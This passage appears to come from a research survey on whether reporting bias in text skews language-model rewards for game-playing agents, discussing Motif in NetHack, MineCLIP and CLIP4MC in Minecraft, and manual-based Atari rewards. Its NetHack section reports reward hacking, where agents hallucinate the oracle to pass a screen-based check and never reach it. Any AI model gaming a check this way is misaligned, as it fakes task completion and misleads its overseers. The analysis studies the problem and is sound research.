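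A rival explanation is that impossible events break a simple rule. Only living things buy things, so a model can reject a laptop as the buyer without knowing how often events happen. There is no such rule for choosing between a nanny and a boy, who are both alive.

Models don't reliably reject impossible events either. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of whether an event is possible separately from the effect of whether its words are related. Under some conditions, all the models they tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Reporting bias can't explain this, because people don't report brakes giving out tickets. The more likely cause is that "brake" is related to "car". Some of the errors on unlikely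 events may have the same cause. A model that rewards an agent could also favour a caption because its words fit the theme of the game.

### Tests of current models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Shwartz and Choi's comparison with current models. A direct test would compare a model's estimates of how often everyday events happen with both their real frequencies and their frequencies in text. Several recent studies cover parts of this comparison.

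The broadest study, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), is a benchmark that tests whether models have learned how traits are distributed in real populations, such as the sex of computer science graduates in the United States. The models did poorly overall. This weakens the case that models learn accurate statistics just by training on enough text, but their errors may come from missing information as easily as from a skew towards the remarkable.

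The evidence on daily routines is indirect but a little more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) used models to predict people's answers to a survey about disaster preparedness. For questions about routine use of time, adding details about each respondent beyond basic demographics did not measurably improve the predictions. The study's explanation is that the model already learns enough about routine behaviour in training. *XChoice* (2026) is better suited to the subject because it compares how people and models divide up a day. It uses records from 4,307 Americans, who spent an average of 578 minutes on sleep and personal care and 247 on work. But it studies the trade-offs behind these choices and does not measure how often people write about them.

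*OptimismBench* (2026) tests how models judge the likely outcome of everyday situations, such as whether someone will keep up an exercise routine. On questions about health habits, GPT-5.4-mini was too optimistic by 19.9 percentage points, while Anthropic's Sonnet was too pessimistic by 10.2. These models presumably learned from much of the same internet text. If reporting bias were the main cause, they should err in the same direction, so differences in later training probably matter more here. The language of the question also affected the answers; Gemini Flash was more biased in all five other languages tested than in English.

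The clearest link between news coverage and a model's estimates comes from *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), which had models forecast whether territory in Ukraine would change hands. Without any news, the models overestimated the chance of a capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points. With English-language news in the prompt, the average overestimate rose to 3.4 points, almost as high as the 3.5 on the prediction market Polymarket. When the added material moved a forecast towards capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. Forecasts based on charts alone were better than those that also used the news.

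Reporting bias would produce roughly this pattern, because journalists report advances but usually don't report that a front line hasn't moved. The comparison with and without news also makes it fairly clear that the articles caused the extra error, but it doesn't show where the original 2.0 points came from. This kind of bias accounted for only 2% to 9% of the total error. Documents in the prompt could still add their own skew to a language-model reward, even if training has left the model with reasonable beliefs.

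None of these studies tests whether frequency in text affects what a model rates as good. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) comes closest. It used ten reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, to rate single words as responses to different prompts. With a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Seven also did so with a prompt about the "worst" thing. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so the study repeated the analysis with each word's sentiment held constant. The effect then remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". The study suggests that this bias toward common words comes from the text used to train the underlying models. However, a common word isn't the same as a common topic, and results for single words may not apply to descriptions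 of what an agent did.

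## NetHack agents rewarded for game messages

NetHack is a single-player game in which the player must explore a randomly generated dungeon, find the Amulet of Yendor on the lowest level, and carry it back out. Death is permanent, so a good player manages food and health as carefully as fights. People have written about the game for decades, so a language model trained on internet text has probably learned a fair amount about it.

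Klissarov and colleagues built Motif for NetHack and published lists of the game messages it rewards most and least, which makes the method unusually easy to inspect. They didn't set out to test reporting bias, so any conclusion about it from their results is an inference, and several of the results have simpler explanations.

### From messages to reward

Motif starts from recorded games. The team trained an ordinary agent to maximise NetHack's score for a billion steps and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps. They did this ten times from different random starts, which gave about 10,000 games by players of very mixed ability. The recordings contain what the game displayed, but not the agent's actions or rewards.

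The team then drew 500,000 pairs of screens from the recordings and gave the message on each screen to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They prompted the model to write out background knowledge about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then pick the one more likely to make progress towards the goal, with the option of declining to choose. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of pairs. Its input did not include the map, the character's health or the action that produced the message.

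Screens without a message seem to have played only a small part in this. At most 20% of NetHack's screens show a message, so two screens picked at random would both lack one at least 64% of the time. But the team found identical messages in only about 5% to 10% of pairs, counting two blanks as identical, so most of the screens they compared must have had messages.

How often the blank message is compared with others can affect whether an agent learns. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) built a variant that collects its comparisons while the agent plays. When they removed duplicate messages from its data, the agent failed to learn. They suspect this happened because the blank message, which the agent saw most often, became one of about 70,000 messages, so the language model rarely judged it.

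Asking Llama 2 about every step of every game would be far too slow, so the Motif team trained a small network, the reward model, to reproduce its choices. For each pair, let y be 1 if Llama 2 chose the first message, 0 if it chose the second, and ½ if it declined. Let P be the reward model's probability that the first message is better, which depends on the difference between the two messages' values. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

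$$L = -\big[\, y \ln P + (1-y) \ln (1-P) \,\big]$$

and training lowers the average loss over all pairs. If the first message's value is higher by 1, P is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if Llama 2 chose the first message and 1.31 if it chose the second. When Llama 2 declines to choose, equal values give the lowest loss.

The agent doesn't receive these values directly. The team first rescales them, sets every value below a threshold to zero, and applies count normalisation:

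$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r(m)}{N(m)^{3}} & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r(m) is the rescaled value of message m, and N(m) is how many times that exact message has appeared in the current game. The threshold ε is the median value and is meant to remove noise from an imperfect judge. A new agent then learns to play by reinforcement learning, using either this reward alone or a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own.

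### What the reward model rates highest and lowest

The published lists contain 21 highly rated messages and 16 that rank at the bottom. They come from the default prompt. The table gives examples of each kind:

| Subject | Rated highest | Rated lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | "The door opens."; "You find a hidden passage." | none |
| Fighting | "You kill the newt!"; "The black naga hatchling bites!" | "It hits!"; "You miss it." |
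| Food | an offer to eat a sewer rat corpse | "You are beginning to feel hungry." |
| Pets | none | "You kick the kitten."; "You swap places with your kitten." |
| Other | "It's a wall." | "Core dumped." |

Six of the 21 top messages are about getting further into the dungeon: doors, a hidden passage, a boulder pushed aside and a staircase. Four are kills. How dramatic the events are doesn't explain this ranking well. Opening a door is dull, newts are among the weakest monsters in the game, and hardly anybody reports walking into a wall. Collapsing under a heavy load and kicking a kitten rank at the bottom, though both would make decent stories. The model seems able to distinguish striking events that help from those that harm, which a simple count of mentions couldn't do.

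Messages about eating also rank higher than the reporting-bias argument would predict. In two of the top messages, the game offers the agent a corpse to eat, while warnings of hunger and weakness rank near the bottom. Llama 2 has apparently learned that eating is good and starving is bad, even if players seldom mention their meals. However, the agent earns the reward as soon as the offer appears, even if it then declines to eat.

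One pattern does look like salience. Five of the 16 lowest-ranked messages mention an "it", NetHack's word for a creature the player can't see, as in "It hits!" But a bite from a black naga hatchling ranks near the top, although being bitten is no better for the agent than being hit. Messages about hitting a named monster also rank high, while one about hitting "it" is at the bottom, though that message also reports hunger. The reward model may give a fight a higher reward when the caption names the opponent. Unseen opponents are also more dangerous, so a good judge might produce some of the same gap. Comparing the same fight with and without the monster's name would help settle this.

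Klissarov and colleagues report a different flaw, a general bias towards longer messages, which they say may make the reward worse. The bias doesn't show at the extremes of the ranking, where the top messages average 5.7 words and the bottom ones 5.9, excluding the key prompts. It may still affect the middle, which matters because the median cut-off falls there.

Length bias is common in automated judges and can favour either long or short text. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes a writing model that raised its reward mainly by giving longer answers, which human raters disliked. *CapRL++* (2026) tested two judges of image captions and found that one favoured overly short captions and the other overly long ones. It traces the preference for short captions to training data full of captions that name only the main objects. A judge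 trained on text that leaves things out can thus learn to reward omissions, which is close to the mechanism reporting bias would need to affect rewards.

Llama 2's written explanations are another reason for caution. In one example, it compared a message about a staircase up and an orcish helm with a message about solid stone. It chose the first, explaining that stairs suggest a way deeper into the dungeon, even though this staircase leads up. The choice may still be right, since a helmet is useful, but the stated reason seems to rest on a familiar association between stairs and descending.

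A 2024 comparison of reward methods by Klissarov and colleagues gives better evidence that rewards of this kind follow progress. They checked learned rewards against agents' value estimates, which are forecasts of future reward. In three domains, the learned rewards agreed more closely with the forecasts of well-trained agents than with those of beginners. A reward based on drama alone would not normally do this, unless dramatic moments also lead to success.

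None of this measures reporting bias directly. That would require counting how often people write about each event and how often it happens in the game, then checking whether the reporting rate predicts the reward when the event's real usefulness is held constant. The Motif paper doesn't include such a test. Its recordings also come from agents that mostly stay in the early game, so the lists contain newts and sewer rats but no dragons, the monsters about which players' stories would be most skewed.

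### The prompt and the control agent

Some of the ranking comes from the default prompt's hints about kills, gold and stairs. Six of the 21 top messages match those hints exactly: four report kills, one a descent and one a find of gold. The prompt doesn't mention doors, boulders or corpses, so the high ratings for messages about them must come from what Llama 2 has learned or how it interprets the general instruction to raise the score.

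The team's zero-knowledge prompt omits these hints. It still names NetHack and asks for its goal, but Llama 2 has to infer what good play looks like. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still scored well, although restoring the one sentence of hints improved the score significantly. Text about NetHack can therefore supply a workable idea of good play without the hints. The published lists don't include a full ranking for this prompt, which would be the best place to look for reporting bias.

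Another comparison removes the language model and gives every message a reward of 1, so the agent gets as much for bumping into a wall as for finding a staircase. If Motif worked merely because it rewards steps with text, this control should have done about as well, but Klissarov and colleagues report that none of their additional baselines, including this one, was competitive with Motif. Llama 2's judgments therefore contribute something useful. The control can't show whether they also contain a smaller skew towards events that people like to write about, because a skewed reward can still be helpful.

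The team also measured how much a sentence in the prompt can change an agent's behaviour. They wrote prompts that each favoured one of gold, stairs or combat and discouraged the other two. Compared with the zero-knowledge prompt, the gold prompt produced agents that collected 106% more gold, and the combat prompt produced agents that made 150% more kills. The stairs prompt increased descents by only 17%. Under the combat prompt, the reward even favoured attacking the agent's own dog, which ranked near the bottom under the default prompt.

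These large effects could outweigh any skew from internet text. A designer who wanted an agent to look after itself could presumably request that in the prompt too, but none of the three prompts included such a request.

### What the count term does to routine events

Suppose an agent eats the same food ten times in a game, and each meal produces an identical message worth 1. With an exponent of 3, the total reward is

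$$1 + \frac{1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{3^3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10^3} \approx 1.20$$

Ten messages that are all different and worth 1 each earn 10. The exponent decides how severe the penalty for repetition is:

| Exponent | Ten identical messages | Ten different messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no count term) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 10 |
| 3 (Motif) | 1.20 | 10 |

Even if the reward model assigned each meal a value of 5, ten meals would earn only 6.0 in total, less than the 10 from ten different events worth 1 each. An agent trained this way could neglect eating even if the language model had learned from perfectly balanced text. The agent would still have an indirect reason to eat, because it needs food to stay alive.

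The count applies to exact wording, so the reward also depends on how NetHack's programmers wrote the messages. Killing a newt and killing a gecko produce different messages, so each starts at full value. Picking up three gold pieces and picking up four also count as separate events. An agent that kills ten newts earns about 1.2 units, while one that kills ten different kinds of monster earns 10. The term therefore favours activities that the game describes in varied language, such as combat. It also favours eating to some extent, since a message can name the food, but ten identical rations provide little variety.

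When the team removed the term, agents fell into endless loops. Llama 2 gave high ratings to messages about armour and weapons because putting on better equipment is standard advice, but the version of the game used for the score task has no actions for doing so. The agents therefore kept going after items they couldn't use. This happened partly because people write about the full game, while the agents were playing a restricted version. It wasn't a case of text overreporting dramatic events.

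Other rewards have also needed a count term. Zheng and colleagues found that a similarity reward did well in NetHack with a count term, but its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tested when they removed the term. In the 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues could drop the term only by asking for preferences during training and giving the model sequences of observations instead of single ones.

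Because of the median threshold, the agent never receives a penalty for getting hungry. The reward model could supply one, since it ranks messages about growing hungry and weak at the bottom, but the threshold sets the value of every message in the bottom half to zero. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold reduces noise but loses some of the reward's meaning.

### How the agents played

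Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher NetHack score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. The score-trained agents hurried down through the dungeon, where new levels bring gold and points but also monsters they were too weak to fight. The Motif agents killed more monsters, gained more experience and stayed alive longer.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from an agent that sacrifices its upkeep for excitement. The comparison is only with a reckless player, though, and the agent may live longer because it fights better, not because it eats better. The standard learning environment doesn't let agents eat most of the food they carry, so the team added an action that makes the agent eat one of its items at random, which let agents learn when to eat but not choose what.

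A higher score also doesn't always mean real progress towards winning, so *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a second measure based on human games. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained for the score rarely managed tasks such as trading with shopkeepers or reaching particular areas. Motif did little better, even when trained for each task, finding the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 9% of games and the oracle's level in 2%.

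One of the tasks included upkeep. The agent had to discover the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach the oracle's level. Motif never completed it. MaestroMotif, which trains separate skills and combines them with a program, succeeded 7.9% of the time. Motif's failure is weak evidence of a problem with eating in particular, since it also scored zero on the other two multi-step tasks, one of which was mainly about gold and killing monsters.

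The agent starts each game with a pet that can help it in fights. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the agent more. The agent trained on the game score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, while the agent trained on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time. The second figure has a margin of 25 percentage points, so the Motif agents must have varied a lot from run to run.

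Klissarov and colleagues interpret the difference as agreement with human intuition, and the low ratings for kicking the kitten support this. But the threshold sets the reward for those messages to zero, so the agent lacks the strong incentive to hurt its pet that the score provides, but isn't penalized for doing so. An agent with no preference about pets might also kill them in a third of games, by accident or neglect. The rate for the control agent, which gets the same reward for every message, would have been a useful comparison.

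### The hallucinated oracle

In the oracle task, the environment gives a reward of 50 when the agent stands next to the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained on this reward combined with Motif's succeeded about 30% of the time, but when the team watched them play, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level.

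The agents had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until they met a yellow mold, a fungus-like monster. They killed it and ate the corpse, which made the character hallucinate and see monsters in the wrong shapes. They then had to stay close to a monster without attacking it, and survive until it looked like the oracle. The environment only checked what appeared on the screen, so it marked the task complete.

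Agents trained on the environment's reward alone didn't find the trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour together. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as the discovery of a previously unknown fault in the environment, and repeats the team's suggestion that Motif comes across rarer parts of the game because it explores more deeply than other methods.

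Reporting bias is unlikely to explain why agents learned to hallucinate an oracle, even though it is the kind of event players would write about. The reward of 50 came from the environment, which checked for success incorrectly. The language model may have contributed by favouring messages about eating. Offers to eat a corpse are among the highest-rated messages, so Motif's reward would draw agents to corpses, including those of yellow molds, and make the trick easier to find. The team didn't test this explanation.

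Rewording the prompt eliminated the trick. The new prompt requires much the same judgment, but it uses the word "messages" for the descriptions and includes an instruction to comment on uncertainty. Agents trained with the new prompt went down through the dungeon to find the real oracle. The two prompts gave similar results on the score task. When the team instead changed the task so that hallucinating agents couldn't succeed, Motif still solved it, though less often.

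This sensitivity to prompt wording makes it difficult to attribute any single behaviour to the model's training text. Both prompts went to the same Llama 2 model, with the same reporting bias, yet the agents behaved completely differently. Convincing evidence would require the same skew to appear across several wordings.

### Reruns with newer models

Motif's original results improved with the size of the language model. When the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 supplied the preferences, agents reached the third dungeon level more often and completed the oracle task much more consistently than with the 7- or 13-billion-parameter version. Zheng and colleagues reran Motif's published code with the later Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the score and oracle tasks. They concluded that the smaller model was good enough to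 judge these messages.

The small model could still have reporting bias, since both sizes could share the same skew and train equally good agents. Zheng and colleagues also found that labels of "helpful" or "unhelpful" worked about as well as a full ranking. So in the early game, it may not matter much if a model slightly overrates a kill relative to an open door, as long as it labels both as helpful.

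In a 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues used the Motif setup in NetHack with Llama 3. Across the comparison's four domains, agents trained on model preferences averaged 89.9, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. For MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues used Llama 3.1. Game messages alone didn't give the model enough context to judge specific skills, so they added the character's dungeon level and experience level, along with changes over the previous 100 steps.

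These NetHack studies all used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models may rank the same messages differently, and the ratings of dull events would be especially worth repeating. A 2026 rerun of Motif used a different environment, where the agent pursues goals that the judging model can't see. According to *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), the method failed there because turning left, picking something up or doing nothing could each be right, depending on the hidden goal. The model still referred to a goal or mission in 78.8% of its answers.

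This weakness is hard to see in NetHack because the model's training text already covers what players are trying to do. The zero-knowledge prompt works for the same reason. If the designer doesn't provide a goal, the model can infer one from what people have written about the game. This is convenient, but any skew in those accounts can directly skew the reward.

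## Rewards drawn from Minecraft videos and game manuals

In NetHack, programmers wrote the messages that the judging model compared. Minecraft, a building and survival game with no score or fixed story, has no such running text, so researchers used the huge number of videos that players upload, most of them with commentary. Reporting bias affects the reward more directly here, because players choose what to record, cut and mention.

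### What players show and what they skip

Video makers need to keep viewers watching, so they have good reason to cut the walk home or talk about something else while their character eats. Wikis list items and rules, and walkthroughs can skip whatever any player would do anyway. If reporting rates vary by genre in this way, videos should omit more routine upkeep than wikis or walkthroughs do. This is only a hypothesis, since nobody appears to have published counts of both how often Minecraft players eat or mend their tools and how often they mention it.

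The nearest evidence comes from how-to videos on subjects like cooking. *Video-Text Representation Learning via Differentiable Weak Temporal Alignment* (2022) points out that people may skip demonstrating a step when the narration is clear enough, or skip narrating it when the demonstration is clear enough, and that they may describe an action before or after performing it. In an example from *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023), the speech was badly misaligned with the video, while written steps from wikiHow were very generic and often didn't match what the person was doing. *What You Say Is What You Show* (2023) separates speech that is relevant to a scene from speech about an action the viewer can see. These studies try to match words with footage and don't count the actions that nobody describes.

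*MineDojo* (2022) describes the largest Minecraft collection. Fan, Wang and colleagues gathered more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of speech. They also collected 6,735 wiki pages, including a tutorial for a player's first day, and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. They dropped videos with fewer than 100 views and Reddit posts with a score below 5, which probably strengthens any skew towards what people find interesting.

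The narrators average about 127 words a minute, so they are rarely silent for long. If they don't mention their meals, they are presumably talking about something else while they eat.

### How a clip earns a reward

MineCLIP, the reward model that Fan and colleagues trained, uses only the videos. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items, and kept 640,000 passages that contained at least one. For each passage, they picked a random moment while the player was speaking and extracted the surrounding 8 to 16 seconds of video. Even at 16 seconds each, the clips would total about 118 days, or 1% of the footage.

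The keyword search introduces another selection bias because it matches only passages that name an item. It can match "let me eat this bread" but not "I'll wait here until morning", so mentions of waiting and resting are probably rarer in the training data than in the players' speech.

MineCLIP's reward is a form of similarity reward, with v as the encoding of a clip and t as the encoding of a passage. Training raises the following quantity for the true pair, where the sum runs over that passage and the others in the same training batch:

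$$\frac{e^{\,v \cdot t/\lambda}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\,v \cdot t'/\lambda}}$$

The constant λ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. Training matches clips to passages and also passages to clips.

When an agent plays, MineCLIP takes its latest 16 frames and compares them with the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and with some wrong answers, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The result is a probability P that the goal is the best description. With N prompts in total, the reward is

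$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\; 0\right)$$

so the agent earns nothing unless the match is better than a random guess. With ten prompts, a P of 0.35 earns 0.25, and a P of 0.08 earns zero. The formula is still in use: *FOUNDER* (2025) took it over for a baseline that learns from recorded Minecraft play.

The researcher picks the goal in this design. MineCLIP can give an inaccurate reward for shearing a sheep, but it can't change the goal to a more interesting one, such as one involving a dragon.

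### Why mismatched speech could make omission worse

MineCLIP's training objective compares each passage with other passages. This partly corrects for how common a passage is, so MineCLIP may not give low scores to events that narrators seldom mention.

Suppose an event is visible in a share p of all clips. Narrators mention it with probability R when it is on screen and with probability q when it isn't. R is a reporting rate for a single clip. With unlimited data and randomly chosen wrong answers, the exponential of the model's score becomes proportional to how much more likely the mention is for clips that show the event than for clips in general:

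$$\frac{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{shown})}{P(\text{mention})} = \frac{R}{pR + (1-p)\,q}$$

If people only talked about what was on screen, q would be zero and R would cancel, leaving 1/p. An event that narrators mention one time in fifty would then score as high as one they mention most of the time, if both were on screen equally often.

Real narrators talk about things that aren't on screen. In an invented example, two events each appear in 1% of clips, and narrators mention each in 1% of the clips that don't show it. They mention the dramatic event in 60% of the clips that show it and the dull one in 2%. The ratio of an event's mention rate in clips that show it to its mention rate across all clips is then about 38 for the dramatic event and 2 for the dull one. Mismatched speech weakens the signal most for events people seldom mention, so matching speech to clips more accurately might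 also reduce the effect of reporting bias. Nobody has tested this on Minecraft data, and a model with limited data may learn rarely mentioned events poorly even when the speech matches.

### Results against hand-written rewards

Fan and colleagues trained agents on twelve tasks. The simulator can check for success on eight of them, and for these they compared MineCLIP with hand-written rewards. The hand-written reward for milking a cow, for example, rewarded the agent for getting closer to the cow than it had been before, and added 200 points when it got the milk. This reward uses exact distances from the simulator, which MineCLIP doesn't have. A third group of agents received only a reward for success, which the MineCLIP agents also received on these tasks.

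| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

The average success rates are about 37% for MineCLIP and 45% for the hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and called the two comparable, but a test on eight tasks would miss a fairly large gap. They also count three tasks on which MineCLIP won, but that count relies on a simpler version of the model, which did better than the main version against zombies and much worse with animals. Adding MineCLIP to a reward for success alone clearly helps a lot. Agents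 trained with the general image model it started from, which had no training on Minecraft videos, did not succeed at any of the eight tasks.

The low figure for sheep in the table may owe more to unstable training than to the reward. When Fan and colleagues trained a single agent to imitate successful runs from all twelve tasks, it sheared a sheep 73.5% of the time. The gap between cows and sheep should therefore not be read as a sign of what players like to talk about.

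The other four tasks had no automatic check, and two of them were very dull. Agents dug a hole in 91.6% of attempts and laid a carpet in 97.6%. These figures are circular because MineCLIP supplied both the reward and the success labels, but its labels closely matched human ones on 200 runs of each task. Video can thus provide a usable reward for dull actions, at least when a researcher names them, which slightly eases the worry about reporting bias.

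MineDojo includes two survival tasks, in which the agent grows hungry and has to get through the night, but Fan and colleagues didn't train agents on them. They also left health and hunger out of the agents' observations. Their results therefore can't show whether a reward learned from videos leads agents to neglect food.

### Whether the score follows progress

A reward for matching a description can be high long before the agent has done anything. On tasks with a fixed target, such as finding a portal to another world, Fan and colleagues found that the raw score could lead an agent to stare at the target without moving closer. They fixed this by rewarding the change in the score:

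$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

The changes in score over an episode, summed without discounting, equal the last score minus the first, so an agent gets no reward for staring. Rewarding these changes worked badly for tasks with animals, which move around. Agents trained this way never succeeded at hunting a cow and milked one only 7.6% of the time.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, traced some of MineCLIP's problems to its data. Much of the footage had nothing to do with basic play, and the speech often didn't match the screen. They made new transcripts with a better speech recogniser, split each clip where the scene changed, and kept the segment that best matched the words. They then kept half of the 1.28 million pairs, preferring clips in which the creature or object named in the speech filled much of the screen. They used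 MineCLIP for the matching at several of these steps, so some of its mistakes may have carried over into the cleaned data.

Their own reward model, CLIP4MC, adds a trick to make the score rise as the agent approaches its target. During training it sometimes swaps the correct video for a wrong one, and does so more often when the target looks small:

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{target's share of the screen}}{0.02},\; 0\right)$$

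The chance of a swap is 25% when a cow fills 1% of the screen and zero when it fills 2% or more. The model becomes less confident about distant cows, so the reward rises as the agent walks towards one.

The swap helped most in hunting, where the animal runs away and the agent has to keep chasing it:

| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
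| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

The 11.6% for cows is far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues reported. Fan and colleagues used extra training techniques that Jiang and colleagues left out, and the two setups differed in other ways, so only comparisons within each study are fair. The benefit of cleaning the data alone is uncertain because most of the figures in the middle column have a standard error of about 10 points. The three models scored much closer together on the easier milking, shearing and fighting tasks.

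The agent trained to hunt chickens with rewards from the released MineCLIP learned to look at the sky. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to speech that didn't match the video, and the agent trained on cleaned data did behave more sensibly. The problem was how text was paired with video. Reporting bias would explain higher rewards for exciting events than for dull ones, but not for an empty sky than for a chicken.

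Jiang and colleagues also measured how closely each reward followed the apparent size of the cow over 5,000 steps. The correlation was 0.62 for the released MineCLIP, 0.66 for MineCLIP trained on cleaned data and 0.81 for CLIP4MC. The last figure is expected because they trained CLIP4MC to follow size. The hunting results are better evidence that this training is useful.

A target's size on screen is a poor guide to upkeep. It measures visual salience, and it works in hunting because a good hunter has to get close to the animal. Jiang and colleagues admit that it can't track progress in digging a hole, since there is no hole to approach until the agent has dug one. Waiting for daylight and keeping a reserve of food also have no target to approach.

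Better matching between speech and screen doesn't always give a better reward. The version of MineCLIP that skipped the filter for object size was slightly better at finding the right passage for a video, but averaged fewer successes at hunting cows. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) found that a training objective from 2015 could beat the current best ones when the data and underlying model were held constant, so much of the apparent progress in this field may come from differences in data and models. Jiang and colleagues at least compared CLIP4MC with a model of the same design trained on the same clips.

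*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for progress by combining two rewards, both learned from a vision-language model's preferences. One rates the current screen, and the other compares it with the previous screen to judge whether the agent has moved towards the goal or away from it. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier rewards from vision-language models. A routine action such as eating might still look like no progress, or even a step back, because a meal returns the food bar to how it looked earlier in the game.

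### Rewards from a manual

Game manuals are for people who haven't played yet. Their writers can't assume that readers know the routine steps, and they don't need to entertain anyone, so manuals should leave out less of the dull material than videos do.

In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) built rewards from the manuals of four Atari games: Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. Their method, Read and Reward, first uses a small language model to copy out the passages that answer four general questions, such as what the objective is. It also uses a standard word-frequency measure to pick the ten objects that stand out most in the text, and looks up what happens when the player hits each one. A larger model, Macaw, receives these extracts and answers yes or no to whether the player should hit each object to win. The agent then gets +5 for a yes or −5 for a no whenever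 that object touches the player's character.

The extraction is imperfect. For Skiing, it gave the objective as reaching the bottom in the fastest time, followed by "Have fun and god bless!" The manual never warns that hitting a tree lowers the final result, though this follows because skiers lose time when they hit an obstacle and the aim is to finish quickly. The second model, Macaw, can infer this unstated fact and pass it on to the reward.

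Wu and colleagues made three of the games harder by withholding the score until the end. With an older learning algorithm, A2C, the manual improved the Tennis score from −23 to −5 and the Ms. Pac-Man score from 452 to 580. With the stronger Agent57, it raised the Breakout score from 2 to 38. Over three repeated A2C runs, the Ms. Pac-Man gain was about as large as the spread between runs, while the Tennis gain was far larger. Wu and colleagues report an average of −4.5 for the repeated A2C runs on Breakout, which must be an error because the game doesn't deduct points.

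For these three games, the agent also got the exact positions of objects from the game's memory. It used the screen alone only in Skiing, where it did about 60% better than random play but fell well short of Agent57, which had needed far more training. The paper gives the difference in training as 1,000 times in one place and more than 10 times in another. When the games awarded points normally, the manual made training faster without improving the final scores.

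The Ms. Pac-Man manual contains the kind of advice that reporting bias should remove. Its advice is to practise clearing the maze of dots before trying to gobble up the ghosts, which puts the dull task before the exciting one. Read and Reward extracted this passage but had no way to reward an agent for following that order. It assigns one fixed answer to each object, so it also can't represent that ghosts are deadly at first and edible after the player takes an energy pill.

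The main scores stayed the same when Wikipedia's gameplay section replaced the manual, even though it had less than four lines on Ms. Pac-Man and the manual had two pages. The yes-or-no question probably explains this. One clear statement that ghosts are dangerous is enough, and repeating it wouldn't raise the penalty. The number of mentions matters only when the method picks its ten objects, and an object left off that list produces no reward.

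Read and Reward also has no count normalisation, so returning a tennis ball for the tenth time can earn as much reward as the first. That suits routine actions better than Motif's reward did in NetHack. However, the method detects only contact between objects, so it misses behaviour that involves none, such as avoiding danger or waiting for the right moment.

These results don't prove that manuals are less biased than videos, because the two projects used different games, models and kinds of reward. A fair comparison would build rewards from both sources for the same tasks, ideally including one of the survival tasks that Fan and colleagues skipped. MineDojo's wiki pages and videos would make this possible. *TextAtari* (2025) instead gives manual excerpts directly to a language model that plays the game, so the text can affect the model's choices without going through a reward.

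### Learning from footage without the speech

Several newer systems ignore what players say. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a vision-language model to rank frames from expert video by progress, then uses the result to train agents without the environment's own reward. It measures the ranking with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0.9 when two neighbouring frames out of five are swapped. The method avoids skewed narration but not skewed editing, since a meal that nobody mentions still appears in the footage unless an editor cut it. Frames from before and after a meal may also be hard to put in order.

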